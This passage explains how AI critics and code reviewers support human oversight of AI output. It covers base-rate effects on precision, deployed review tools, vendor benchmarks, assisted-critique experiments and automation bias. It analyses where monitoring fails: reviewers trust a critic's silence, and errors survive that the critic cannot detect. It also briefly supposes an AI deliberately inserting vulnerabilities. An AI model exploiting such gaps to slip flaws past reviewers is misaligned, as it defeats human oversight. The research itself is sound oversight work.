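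The argument is convincing for everyday programming, but it rests partly on feedback that favours precision, because programmers see every false alarm but don't see the errors the critic missed, at least until something breaks. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to the product's comments were positive, but a critic could raise that figure by commenting less often. They also present the product as a defence against serious vulnerabilities that an AI system might introduce, even deliberately. C_saved is enormous for such errors, so by their own formula even an unlikely suspicion would be worth a programmer's time.

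### How better answers make flags less reliable

A critic's precision also depends on how many of the answers are flawed. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious flaw. The critic flags 16 of these, a recall of 80%, but it also flags 24 of the 80 sound answers, or 30%. Of its 40 flags, 16 are right, a precision of 40%.

Now the author model improves until only 5 answers in 100 are flawed, while the critic stays the same. It flags 4 of the 5 flawed answers and 30% of the 95 sound ones, or 28.5 on average. Its precision is now

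4 / (4 + 28.5) ≈ 12%.

The reviewer has almost as much to check as before, about 33 flags instead of 40, but finds only a quarter as many errors. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the time spent per error rises from 25 minutes to 81. The chance that ten checked flags are all wrong rises from less than 1% to about 27%. After ten wrong flags, a reviewer could reasonably decide that the critic is broken, although its ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones has not changed. To keep 40% of its flags right, the critic would have to cut its false alarms from 30% of the sound answers to about 6%.

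The example generously assumes that the critic still catches 80% of the flaws, even though the mistakes that remain in a better model's work tend to be subtler. If the critic caught only 60%, fewer than 10% of its flags would be right.

OpenAI's figures may show this effect. Its code reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that its coding agent, Codex, wrote without human help. Programmers alter the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes that people wrote. The difference could arise because Codex's work contains fewer errors or because the reviewer is worse at judging code from its own underlying model. The 46% and 53% figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

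The time spent checking is easier to see in security research. Help Net Security also mentions a study by the security company Forescout, in which an automated search of networking software produced 312 distinct candidate flaws. Researchers confirmed 99 of them (32%). The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, or about 48 minutes of validation per confirmed flaw.

### Deployed code reviewers in late 2026

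GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* gives an idea of how common automated reviews of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, have become. GitHub's product now runs several critics on the same change and combines their complaints, at three levels of thoroughness. Help Net Security reports these figures from the company:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics per review | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
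| How complaints are filtered | critics vote | another AI model checks them | another AI model checks and combines them |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Comments per review | just over 1 | just over 1 | about 2 |
| Median time | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

Of GitHub's three review tiers, Lite, Balanced and Max, Balanced had the highest share of comments that pointed to real issues, at 75%. Max caught more issues but was wrong more often, even though another model checked its complaints. The comparison isn't exact, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft.

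Requiring several critics to agree before a comment is published reduces false complaints but misses more real errors. Suppose each of four critics has a 50% chance of reporting a certain real error and a 10% chance of making a certain false complaint. If one report is enough, the real error is published 94% of the time and the false complaint 34%. If two critics must agree, the figures are 69% and 5%. The stricter rule removes most of the false complaints and about a quarter of the real finds. This calculation assumes that the critics err independently, but copies of one model that share a misunderstanding will make the same false complaint.

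GitHub also varies the amount of checking. Its *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) recommends Lite for straightforward changes and Balanced for those that need deeper analysis, and its *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a setting that makes this choice for each pull request. This fits the base-rate argument if routine changes contain fewer serious errors, because a thorough critic would then produce mostly false alarms on them. However, a change that looks routine may still contain a serious error.

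Anthropic's Code Review also filters by vote. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the company's own account from October 2026, several agents look for errors in parallel and others vote on each finding. The system drops remarks purely about style or tidiness and labels the rest "Important", "Nit" or, for errors that predate the change, "Pre-existing". On Anthropic's own Claude Code team, every remaining comment blocks the change until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for closing the discussion, so even a false complaint requires at least a written reply.

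Anthropic reports a different kind of result from GitHub's. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) cites the company's statement that the number of pull requests the Claude Code team accepted more than doubled between June and September, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes. The share also depends on tests, staged releases and the size of each change, so it doesn't measure how many errors Code Review caught or how many of its complaints were true.

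OpenAI's evidence is mostly about what improves a critic. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole code base and run programs than when it saw only the changed lines. Training it specifically for code review helped further. Newer models may have improved the trade-off again. Webdunia's *GitHub Copilot यूजर्स के लिए खुशखबरी!* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, found about twice as many real errors as GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's early code-review tests, with no loss of precision. If the tests used a fixed list of errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found at most about half of them.

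### OpenCodeReview and the effect of the surrounding tool

Much of a code reviewer's precision comes from the software around the model. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*, compared their own open-source tool with the review commands in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran the tools on 200 real pull requests, for which engineers had verified a list of 1,505 review comments. An AI judge decided whether each new comment raised the same concern as a listed one at the same place in the code. Three of the six models they used illustrate the range:

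| Model | Tool | Comments | Matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | Claude Code | 5,980 | 435 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | OpenCodeReview | 889 | 301 | 33.9% | 20.0% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | Claude Code | 1,200 | 191 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude 4.8 Opus | OpenCodeReview | 465 | 176 | 37.8% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 266 | 74 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 728 | 234 | 32.1% | 15.5% |

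With Claude 4.6 Opus, Claude Code wrote about 30 comments per pull request and OpenCodeReview wrote between four and five. Claude Code found 134 more of the listed problems, but a reviewer would have had to read 5,091 more comments to find them. Across all the models, Claude Code's precision was between 7% and 16%, most often around 8%, and OpenCodeReview's was between 25% and 38%. With GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview was better than Codex on both measures, so its advantage doesn't come only from writing fewer comments.

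OpenCodeReview uses fixed rules to decide which files to review and what to look for, and gives the model a few limited search tools. A second pass then tries to disprove each complaint. It is given only the changed lines and deletes a complaint only if those lines contradict it, because the first pass may have found evidence elsewhere. This rule protects true complaints about other files, but it would also have kept GitHub's false warning about the missing product, since the evidence against that warning was in another file. Li and colleagues credit the second pass with much of the gain in precision, but they didn't test the tool without it.

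### Why the published figures are not comparable

GitHub's critic may not be twice as precise as OpenCodeReview, even though their reported precision is 75% and 34%. Li and colleagues count a comment as wrong if it matches nothing on their list of problems, and they acknowledge that this penalises useful comments about problems not on the list. Suppose a tool writes 100 comments, of which 60 are true, and the list contains half of the real problems. If the true comments are spread evenly across the real problems, only 30 will match, and the measured precision will be 30% instead of 60%. This may lower the score most for a tool that comments on almost everything, because many of its true comments will be too minor for the list.

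Gaps in the list of known errors can make recall look higher than it is, because an error that nobody recorded doesn't count as missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on problems that an earlier version of their reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They point out that this test can't show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. It also leaves out errors that both the earlier version and the programmers overlooked.

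The source of the list of issues also matters. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight leading models, when shown only the changed lines, reported just 15–31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on 350 pull requests. GitHub's estimates of 57–67% come from a different set of issues and from tools that can look at other files. Human reviewers also ask for changes in design or naming, which a tool built to find errors may be designed to leave out.

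Developers also count in different ways. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that programmers adopted, so an accepted nitpick counts as a success and a rejected warning about a real flaw counts as a failure. The unit varies too, because GitHub has started to combine separate comments about the same repeated mistake into fewer comments. A tool that reports the mistake ten times could be credited with ten correct comments, while GitHub's is credited with one.

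Most of these figures come from the tools' developers. GitHub created ReviewBench, the set of 219 pull requests it used to develop its three tiers. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, present it as an open benchmark with evidence from several sources about which problems are real. Carderera de Diego also speaks for the product in Help Net Security's report. Five of the people behind OpenCodeReview helped build the benchmark on which it did best. Qodo, another vendor, tested seven tools on pull requests into which a language model had inserted errors, and ranked its own tool first.

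The choice of tester can change a result by more than the differences between products. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* compares two tests of Greptile's code review tool. Greptile reported 82% recall on 50 pull requests, but the tool scored 45% when its competitor Augment Code ran a test on the same five code bases. With 50 cases, chance alone would explain a difference of about 11 percentage points either way, far less than 37. Greptile and Augment had equal reason to want a score that favored their own product, and DeepSource sells a code reviewer too. Further tests may not settle the matter, because Greptile, Augment and a third tester, Martian, all drew on the same collection of 50 pull requests, according to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*.

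## What reviewers find with a critic's help

Researchers measure how much a critic helps by giving comparable work to reviewers with and without one. OpenAI ran two such experiments, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, with models that are now several generations old. In both experiments, reviewers with a critic reported more flaws. However, OpenAI's critics did not clearly help people choose the better of two answers.

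### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues gave contractors a long passage, a question about it and a summary meant to answer the question. The contractors had to list as many different flaws in the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed and taking as long as they liked. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the critic model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each was, which they could copy into their list and edit. The researchers chose passages longer than those in the critic's training data because they expected it to help more with longer texts, so the gain may be smaller on short ones.

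Each question had three summaries. The model that served as critic wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honest and one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Six people who had not seen the passage before then reviewed one summary each, so that every summary had one reviewer with the critic's help and one without.

With the critic, contractors reported about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They took most of their complaints from the critic and edited only 15.3% of those. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, though contractors also reported more major and critical ones. Most of the extra complaints were about something the summary had left out, and the number of factual errors reported rose modestly.

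The contractors might have reported more flaws only because they accepted false complaints. To check this, Saunders and colleagues showed the complaints about each misleading summary to its writer, who knew what the deliberate flaw was and judged whether the other complaints were valid.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
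| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The paper's own summary reports a 50% gain in deliberate flaws found, but the rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of two-thirds. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. Even with eight complaints and no time limit, contractors missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. Invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because the number of valid complaints increased while their share of the total hardly changed.

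Contractors found more flaws with the critic's help but spent about as long on each summary. In an earlier trial, they took 6.3 minutes per summary and reported 0.74 flaws without help. With four complaints from the critic they took 5.8 minutes and reported 1.06, and with eight they took 6.3 minutes and reported 1.31. Adding supporting quotations to the complaints saved a little under a minute but did not increase the number of flaws found.

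Because the critic had learned from the same group of contractors, Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as helping the group be more careful. A contractor who skims a passage may miss an omission that a colleague would notice, and the critic can point it out as the colleague would.

### Errors in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Python programs that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers were contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and typically spent about fifty minutes on a program. Unaided contractors wrote their critiques from scratch, while assisted contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could change it. When they did, they deleted complaints more often than they added them.

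Other contractors then compared several critiques of the same program side by side. They did not know who or what had written each one, but they could read a description of an error that the program was known to contain. The results depended on whether someone had inserted the error or ChatGPT had made it:

| Type of error | Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | over 80% |
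| Natural | CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| Natural | Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

OpenAI's announcement describes the third result as people with CriticGPT outperforming those without it 60% of the time, but this figure counts a tie as half a win. If raters judged the two critiques equally good for half of the programs, a rate of 60.4% would mean that they preferred the assisted critique for about 35 programs in 100 and the unassisted one for about 15. The figure measures which critique raters liked better overall, not how many errors each contractor found. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 56% to 65%.

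The separate ratings for completeness and false complaints are more informative. Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than unaided contractors did, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer false complaints and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unaided contractors.

All these results for assisted contractors come from natural errors that an earlier contractor had caught, so they can't show how much a critic helps with errors that people usually overlook.

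CriticGPT's lead over contractors was larger on inserted errors, the kind it had mostly trained on. After examining the contractors' critiques, McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the gap, in order of importance: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some errors were very hard to spot. If short reviews are the main reason, part of the benefit could come from any method that makes reviewers more thorough, such as a checklist or a second reviewer. McAleese and colleagues also think some people could outperform the models, although the contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers.

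### Answers already rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to look for errors that people had missed in ChatGPT's training data. It reviewed many answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code, the subject it was trained on. Whenever CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

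The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more flaws to begin with, so these figures don't show that a critique makes a reviewer four times as likely to notice a flaw. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, a second reader would give low ratings to 60. If CriticGPT flagged 250 of them, contractors would give low ratings to the same number. If it flagged 500, they would give low ratings to 120. A fair test would have other contractors review the same flagged answers without the critiques.

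Even in the first case, the critic would have cut the number of answers to reread from 1,000 to 250. McAleese and colleagues also found that they could use the reward model's scores for CriticGPT's critiques to choose which answers to recheck. High-scoring critiques identified a real problem more often and contained fewer false complaints.

Some of the 24% may be mistakes. Nobody independently checked which of these answers were flawed, and OpenAI's announcement acknowledges that contractors sometimes rate an answer wrongly after reading a false complaint. In the other 76% of cases, the contractor had to check a critique that did not substantially lower the rating. McAleese and colleagues still count hundreds of errors found this way, which is enough to show that "flawless" often meant only that one contractor had not noticed a problem.

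### Choosing the better answer

Longer lists of flaws help a programmer repair code, but RLHF depends on people's choices between answers. In the experiment on summaries, contractors found fault with 78% of the model's summaries with the critic, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. If a critic lowers the ratings of good and bad answers equally, their order stays the same and the reward model learns nothing from the extra complaints.

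Saunders and colleagues had first tried to measure choices directly. They treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct and tested whether one person with critiques came closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance, although contractors did compare the answers faster. The team dropped this design because detecting any effect required much more labelling. The design would also count it against a person if a critique helped them see a flaw that all five others had missed.

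McAleese and colleagues avoided this weakness by using programming-contest problems, where automatic tests establish which program is correct. Each contractor saw one program that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. The problems had to be hard enough that people would struggle, and ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, but the critic wrote only one critique of each program. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure.

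This test is also harder than finding flaws because the critic may raise serious objections to both programs. Every serious objection to the correct program is false, so the contractor can't tell which program is correct until they work out which objections are true. With the critic's help, a contractor could write a more complete critique of either program and still choose the wrong one.

These tests suggest that good enough critiques, such as those written by people, can improve people's choices, but that the critiques from OpenAI's models were not yet good enough. Neither paper tested whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model, which would require training one model on assisted ratings and another on unaided ones. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more errors leads to better training data.

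### Later trials

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as an assistant for 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The researchers inserted 48 issues, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors, into 12 small Java and Python programs. People had written the original code, so the study did not test the review of AI output. The developers did 24 reviews without help, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a supposedly automatic review that in fact listed every inserted issue.

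Developers found a median of 50% of the inserted issues both with and without GPT-4's review. The reviews had already listed 42% of the issues on average, so developers who kept those and found half of the rest themselves would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the missing gain partly to developers concentrating on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review is almost exactly zero, but the experiment was small, and the result is compatible with anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a given issue.

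The developers reported more issues in total with GPT-4's review, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7 without it. As with the summaries, many of the additional issues were minor. For example, GPT-4 suggested explanatory comments for code that was already clear, but missed that a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16. With the complete review, developers usually reported every inserted issue, so they were willing to use good review comments when they had them. Even then they saved no time, because they had to understand each one and check it against the code.

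GPT-4 is far weaker than the code reviewers available in late 2026, so a repeat of this trial might well show a gain. Several newer studies of code review don't test this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred to start from an AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examines how often programmers acted on 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Programmers might have found the same problems alone, even when they preferred to start from an AI review or acted on its comments.

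In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the improvements they had asked for, but it also raised many issues they had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Because the overlap was small, a person and a critic could find more together than either does alone, but the study did not test how they work together.

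Newer results on decisions about AI output are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* tested different kinds of help with fact-checking, and only search results with selected evidence made raters significantly more accurate, at 73.3%. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, groups of raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with one kind of assistance, and 64.5% with another.

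*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain, from a trial on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded and a court had to decide whether the creditor's papers were in order. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with ten minutes for each, and decided whether the files met seven legal requirements. The assistant recommended an answer for every requirement and quoted the relevant passages, so, unlike a critic, it also told students when it found nothing wrong.

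With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the five requirements that at least one case failed, wrong rejections of sound papers fell from about 130 to about 70. The published rates imply that, of 89 failures in the files, students with the assistant noticed 75 and unaided students noticed 67. Six of the eight extra catches were on one requirement, that the creditor ask for no more than the original complaint had claimed.

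These students were new to the work, and court staff with months of practice might gain less. The assistant alone was also almost as accurate as the students who used it. But the trial measured correct decisions, which the experiments on written critiques did not, and the pattern of gains supports the premise that checking a complaint can be easier than finding the error. Students saved about 30% of their time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. They saved about 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, where a quotation still left most of the reasoning to them.

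## Relying on the critic's complaints and relying on its silence

In Tufano and colleagues' trial, GPT-4's reviews did not help developers find more of the inserted issues, even though the reviews listed many of them. This may be partly because the developers would have noticed some of the listed issues anyway. They may also have rejected correct complaints, or searched less for the issues GPT-4 had missed.

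### Two kinds of reliance

A reviewer can rely on a critic's complaints by accepting them without checking, or on its silence by not looking for errors in the parts of the answer it doesn't complain about.

A programmer who accepted GitHub's false warning about a missing product would add protection against a crash that could not happen. Experts sometimes accept complaints without fully verifying them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers. One thought a complaint about a missing check was probably correct but admitted to not having read all the code, so the check could have been elsewhere in it.

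People who rely on the critic's silence can overlook the errors it misses. In Tufano and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 missed a hexadecimal conversion error that turns 255 into 377 instead of FF. One test run would have exposed the error, but a developer who read only the lines with comments had no reason to try one.

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, names these habits separately. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. Everyday English uses "reliance" for both, so "accepting complaints" and "trusting silence" are clearer terms.

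Either habit can be right or wrong, depending on the critic:

| What the critic does | What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| makes a true complaint | accepts it | an error caught |
| makes a false complaint | accepts it | a commission error |
| misses an error | doesn't search | an omission error |
| has no complaint about a sound passage | doesn't search | time saved |

The terms for the two errors come from aviation research. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a commission error as following an automated instruction without verifying it, or even though other information contradicts it. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. Because that definition includes a cause, establishing an omission error requires showing that the missed problem is easier to notice without the aid.

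Skitka tested this with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

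Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges and map were always right and the monitor was not.

On the other 88 events, the monitor raised the average number of correct responses from 71.9 to 83.0, a gain of about 11. It lowered it by about 6 on the 12 events where it failed, so over all 100 events students with the monitor got 88.7 right and those without it got 83.7. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), apparently the published account of the same experiment, states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. Judging by the figures in the NASA report, this is true of the events on which the monitor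 failed but not of the total.

The students with the monitor estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Knowing that it could miss events was evidently not enough to make them keep watching the gauges.

### How false alarms and misses affect each kind

Suppose 4 of a program's 100 passages contain an error, and a critic marks three of them along with two sound ones. Only one of the 95 unmarked passages contains an error, so a reviewer who spends an hour searching them can expect to find about a quarter as many errors as in an hour before the critique. The reviewer can reasonably search these passages less, unless the remaining error could do serious harm.

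If the critic marked eight sound passages instead of two, only 3 of its 11 complaints would be true, and the reviewer should check each one more carefully. The unmarked passages would be about as reliable as before, with one error in 89. If the critic instead missed three of the four errors, its silence would be much weaker evidence that a passage is sound. In theory, then, false complaints should only make a reviewer less ready to accept complaints, while misses should only make them search the unmarked passages more thoroughly.

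Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people's reliance on an aid's alarms and their reliance on its silence are not independent. Their 32 students followed a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and had to press a key if its value left a safe range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid sounded 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, and the fourth's missed 32 of the 40 failures but never sounded a false alarm. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had responded correctly.

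Students whose aid gave false alarms responded to 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. They also followed the target less accurately than the group with the perfect aid, even in trials with no alarm and no failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students kept looking at the gauge when the aid was silent, so the false alarms had damaged their trust in its silence too. The extra looking was wasted effort because this aid never missed a failure.

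Eye-tracking supports this explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave pilots aids that were right 60% of the time and erred mainly in one direction. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study drew the pilots' attention to the gauges themselves and away from their other tasks.

The students whose aid missed most failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. But they also made more false reports, responding in 18% of the trials where the aid was correctly silent. They still told failures from normal readings more accurately than the students whose aid gave false alarms.

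A critic that makes many false complaints might therefore keep reviewers searching, but it would also take up their time, and programmers can switch it off. A very good critic gives reviewers little reason to search. The aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment missed 80% of the failures, and people overlooked only 5% of those it missed. Skitka's monitor failed to announce 6% of events, and people overlooked 41% of those. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were different and only Dixon's students learned the right answer after each trial. Code reviewers are closer to Skitka's students in this respect, since an error that both they and the critic missed may come to light months later or never.

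### The share of errors caught

A simple formula separates what the critic contributes from what the reviewer's own search contributes:

D = r·a + (1 − r)·s

D is the share of errors that the reviewer and critic catch together, r is the critic's recall, a is the share of the critic's true complaints that the reviewer accepts, and s is the share of the errors missed by the critic that the reviewer finds. When the reviewer trusts the critic's silence, s falls.

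For a reviewer who finds 50% of errors alone, the formula gives these results:

| | r | a | s | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong critic, reviewer searches as before | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.815 |
| Strong critic, reviewer stops searching | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Weak critic, reviewer searches as before | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Weak critic, reviewer stops searching | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 |

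With the weak critic, a reviewer who stops searching does much worse than one without any help. The critic does harm once s falls below

(0.5 − r·a) / (1 − r) = (0.5 − 0.27) / 0.7 ≈ 0.33.

This threshold is negative for the strong critic, because the reviewer gets above 50% just by accepting its complaints. This critic raises the total even if the reviewer does nothing else.

However, the mix of surviving errors changes. Out of 100 errors, a reviewer working alone misses 50. If the errors the critic misses are no harder to find than the others, 15 of those 50 are among the 30 the critic would miss. With the strong critic and no search by the reviewer, the number of surviving errors falls by a third, to 33.5, but the number of those that the critic missed doubles, to 30. A strong critic can therefore improve reviews on average and still leave errors that are almost all of the kinds it fails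 to detect.

This may be a good trade-off for a programmer, as long as the surviving errors are no more serious than the ones caught. It is more dangerous in RLHF, because a reward model learns from the errors that raters consistently overlook.

The formula leaves out false complaints. A reviewer who accepts every complaint, including the false ones, has a perfect a of 1, so a high a can come from careful checking or from no checking at all. A low s can mean that the reviewer stopped searching or that the errors the critic missed were the hardest ones. To tell which, researchers need to know how many of the same errors people find without the critic.

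### What CriticGPT's contractors did with its complaints

McAleese and colleagues recorded how contractors changed CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors often kept complaints unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

The contractors did not accept everything; they often deleted complaints, many of which were false or minor. But when contractors start from a finished critique, they accept a complaint by default, because they keep it by doing nothing. In the 2022 experiment on summaries, by contrast, contractors had to copy a complaint into their own list before it counted.

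It is harder to say why they added so little. They may have trusted CriticGPT's silence, or they may have searched and found nothing. The finished critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. If completeness is a fair stand-in for the share of errors caught, D was about equal to r, which means that

(1 − r)·s ≈ r·(1 − a).

The contractors' additions only made up for the true complaints they had deleted. With the strong critic's figures of 0.7 and 0.95, s would be about 0.12, far below the 0.5 of a reviewer who searches as before. This only illustrates what equal completeness implies, because those two figures are invented and raters judged completeness on a scale instead of counting errors.

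Contractors who worked alone also wrote short reviews, so some of those with CriticGPT might have stopped early even without it. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often contractors working alone found the errors that CriticGPT missed. The experiment shows that people removed the critic's complaints more than they added their own, but it can't establish that the critic made them search less.

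### Where developers looked after an automated review

Tufano and colleagues designed their trial to examine this more directly. The developers saw GPT-4's review, or the complete review, which listed every inserted issue, as comments beside the code in an editor. They could delete, change or add to these comments, and run the program and its tests. The three conditions covered the same programs equally often, so the places where developers commented can be compared across conditions.

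GPT-4's reviews raised an average of 8.8 issues, and developers kept 7.1 of them. The average share kept per review was 89%. Two other developers rated how serious the issues were from 1 to 3. Inserted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that developers found on their own averaged 1.8, and other issues that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. Developers may have been right to accept most of the complaints, since many were true but minor. The trial didn't measure how often they accepted false ones.

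The effect on their own search is easier to see:

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the finished review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the review provided | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines with comments, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who had GPT-4's review added three fewer issues of their own than developers without it reported in total. Some of that difference is harmless, because GPT-4 had already listed issues they would otherwise have reported themselves. They still did some searching of their own. Those who had the complete review, which already covered every inserted issue, added more than five issues to it.

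Each developer commented on about as many lines with GPT-4's review as without it. But developers who had the review mostly commented where it did, while those working alone chose different places from one another. As a result, the 24 reviews written with GPT-4's help covered 23% fewer different lines than those written without it. For the Java version of a program that converts decimal numbers to other formats, three developers working alone reported a total of eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three developers who had GPT-4's review.

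This loss of variety makes a second reviewer less useful. If two people each find 50% of errors independently, together they find 75%. If both use the strong critic and stop searching, together they find at most the 70% it catches, because neither looks for the rest. Used this way, the critic helps a person working alone but leaves two people finding slightly fewer errors than they would without it.

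The formula gives a rough estimate of s, how thoroughly the developers searched for what GPT-4 had missed. With r at 0.42 and D at 0.5, s is about 0.14 if they kept all the true complaints and about 0.22 if they kept 89% of them. The estimate mixes an average with a median and comes from only 24 reviews. Developers working alone found half of all the inserted issues, but Tufano and colleagues don't report how many they found of the ones GPT-4 had missed. If those issues were harder to find, their difficulty, rather than reliance on GPT-4, explains part of the low value of s.

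The developers were not simply saving themselves work, since they took an average of 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A long list of minor complaints can take up time that a reviewer would otherwise spend searching for problems, even if the reviewer never decides to trust the critic's silence. The developers rated their confidence about the same in both cases, at 3.7 out of 5 with GPT-4's review and 3.5 without it.

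Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues with 85 programmers and students, in which earlier reviewers' comments helped people find certain types of error they would otherwise have overlooked. A critic's complaint might likewise remind people to look for similar errors elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, who were more likely to notice an error when its file came early in the review. A critic's comments probably determine what a reviewer looks at first, so they could also affect which errors the reviewer notices.

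Where developers place comments is also an imperfect guide to where they look, because they may read a function carefully and find nothing wrong with it. Eye-tracking would show where they looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it while developers reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Some passages were labelled as AI-written, although people had written all the code. The experiment tested how beliefs about who wrote the code affect review, and the developers had no critique to follow. Replacing the labels with a critique could establish whether reviewers skip the lines it doesn't mention.

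### Evidence from current code review

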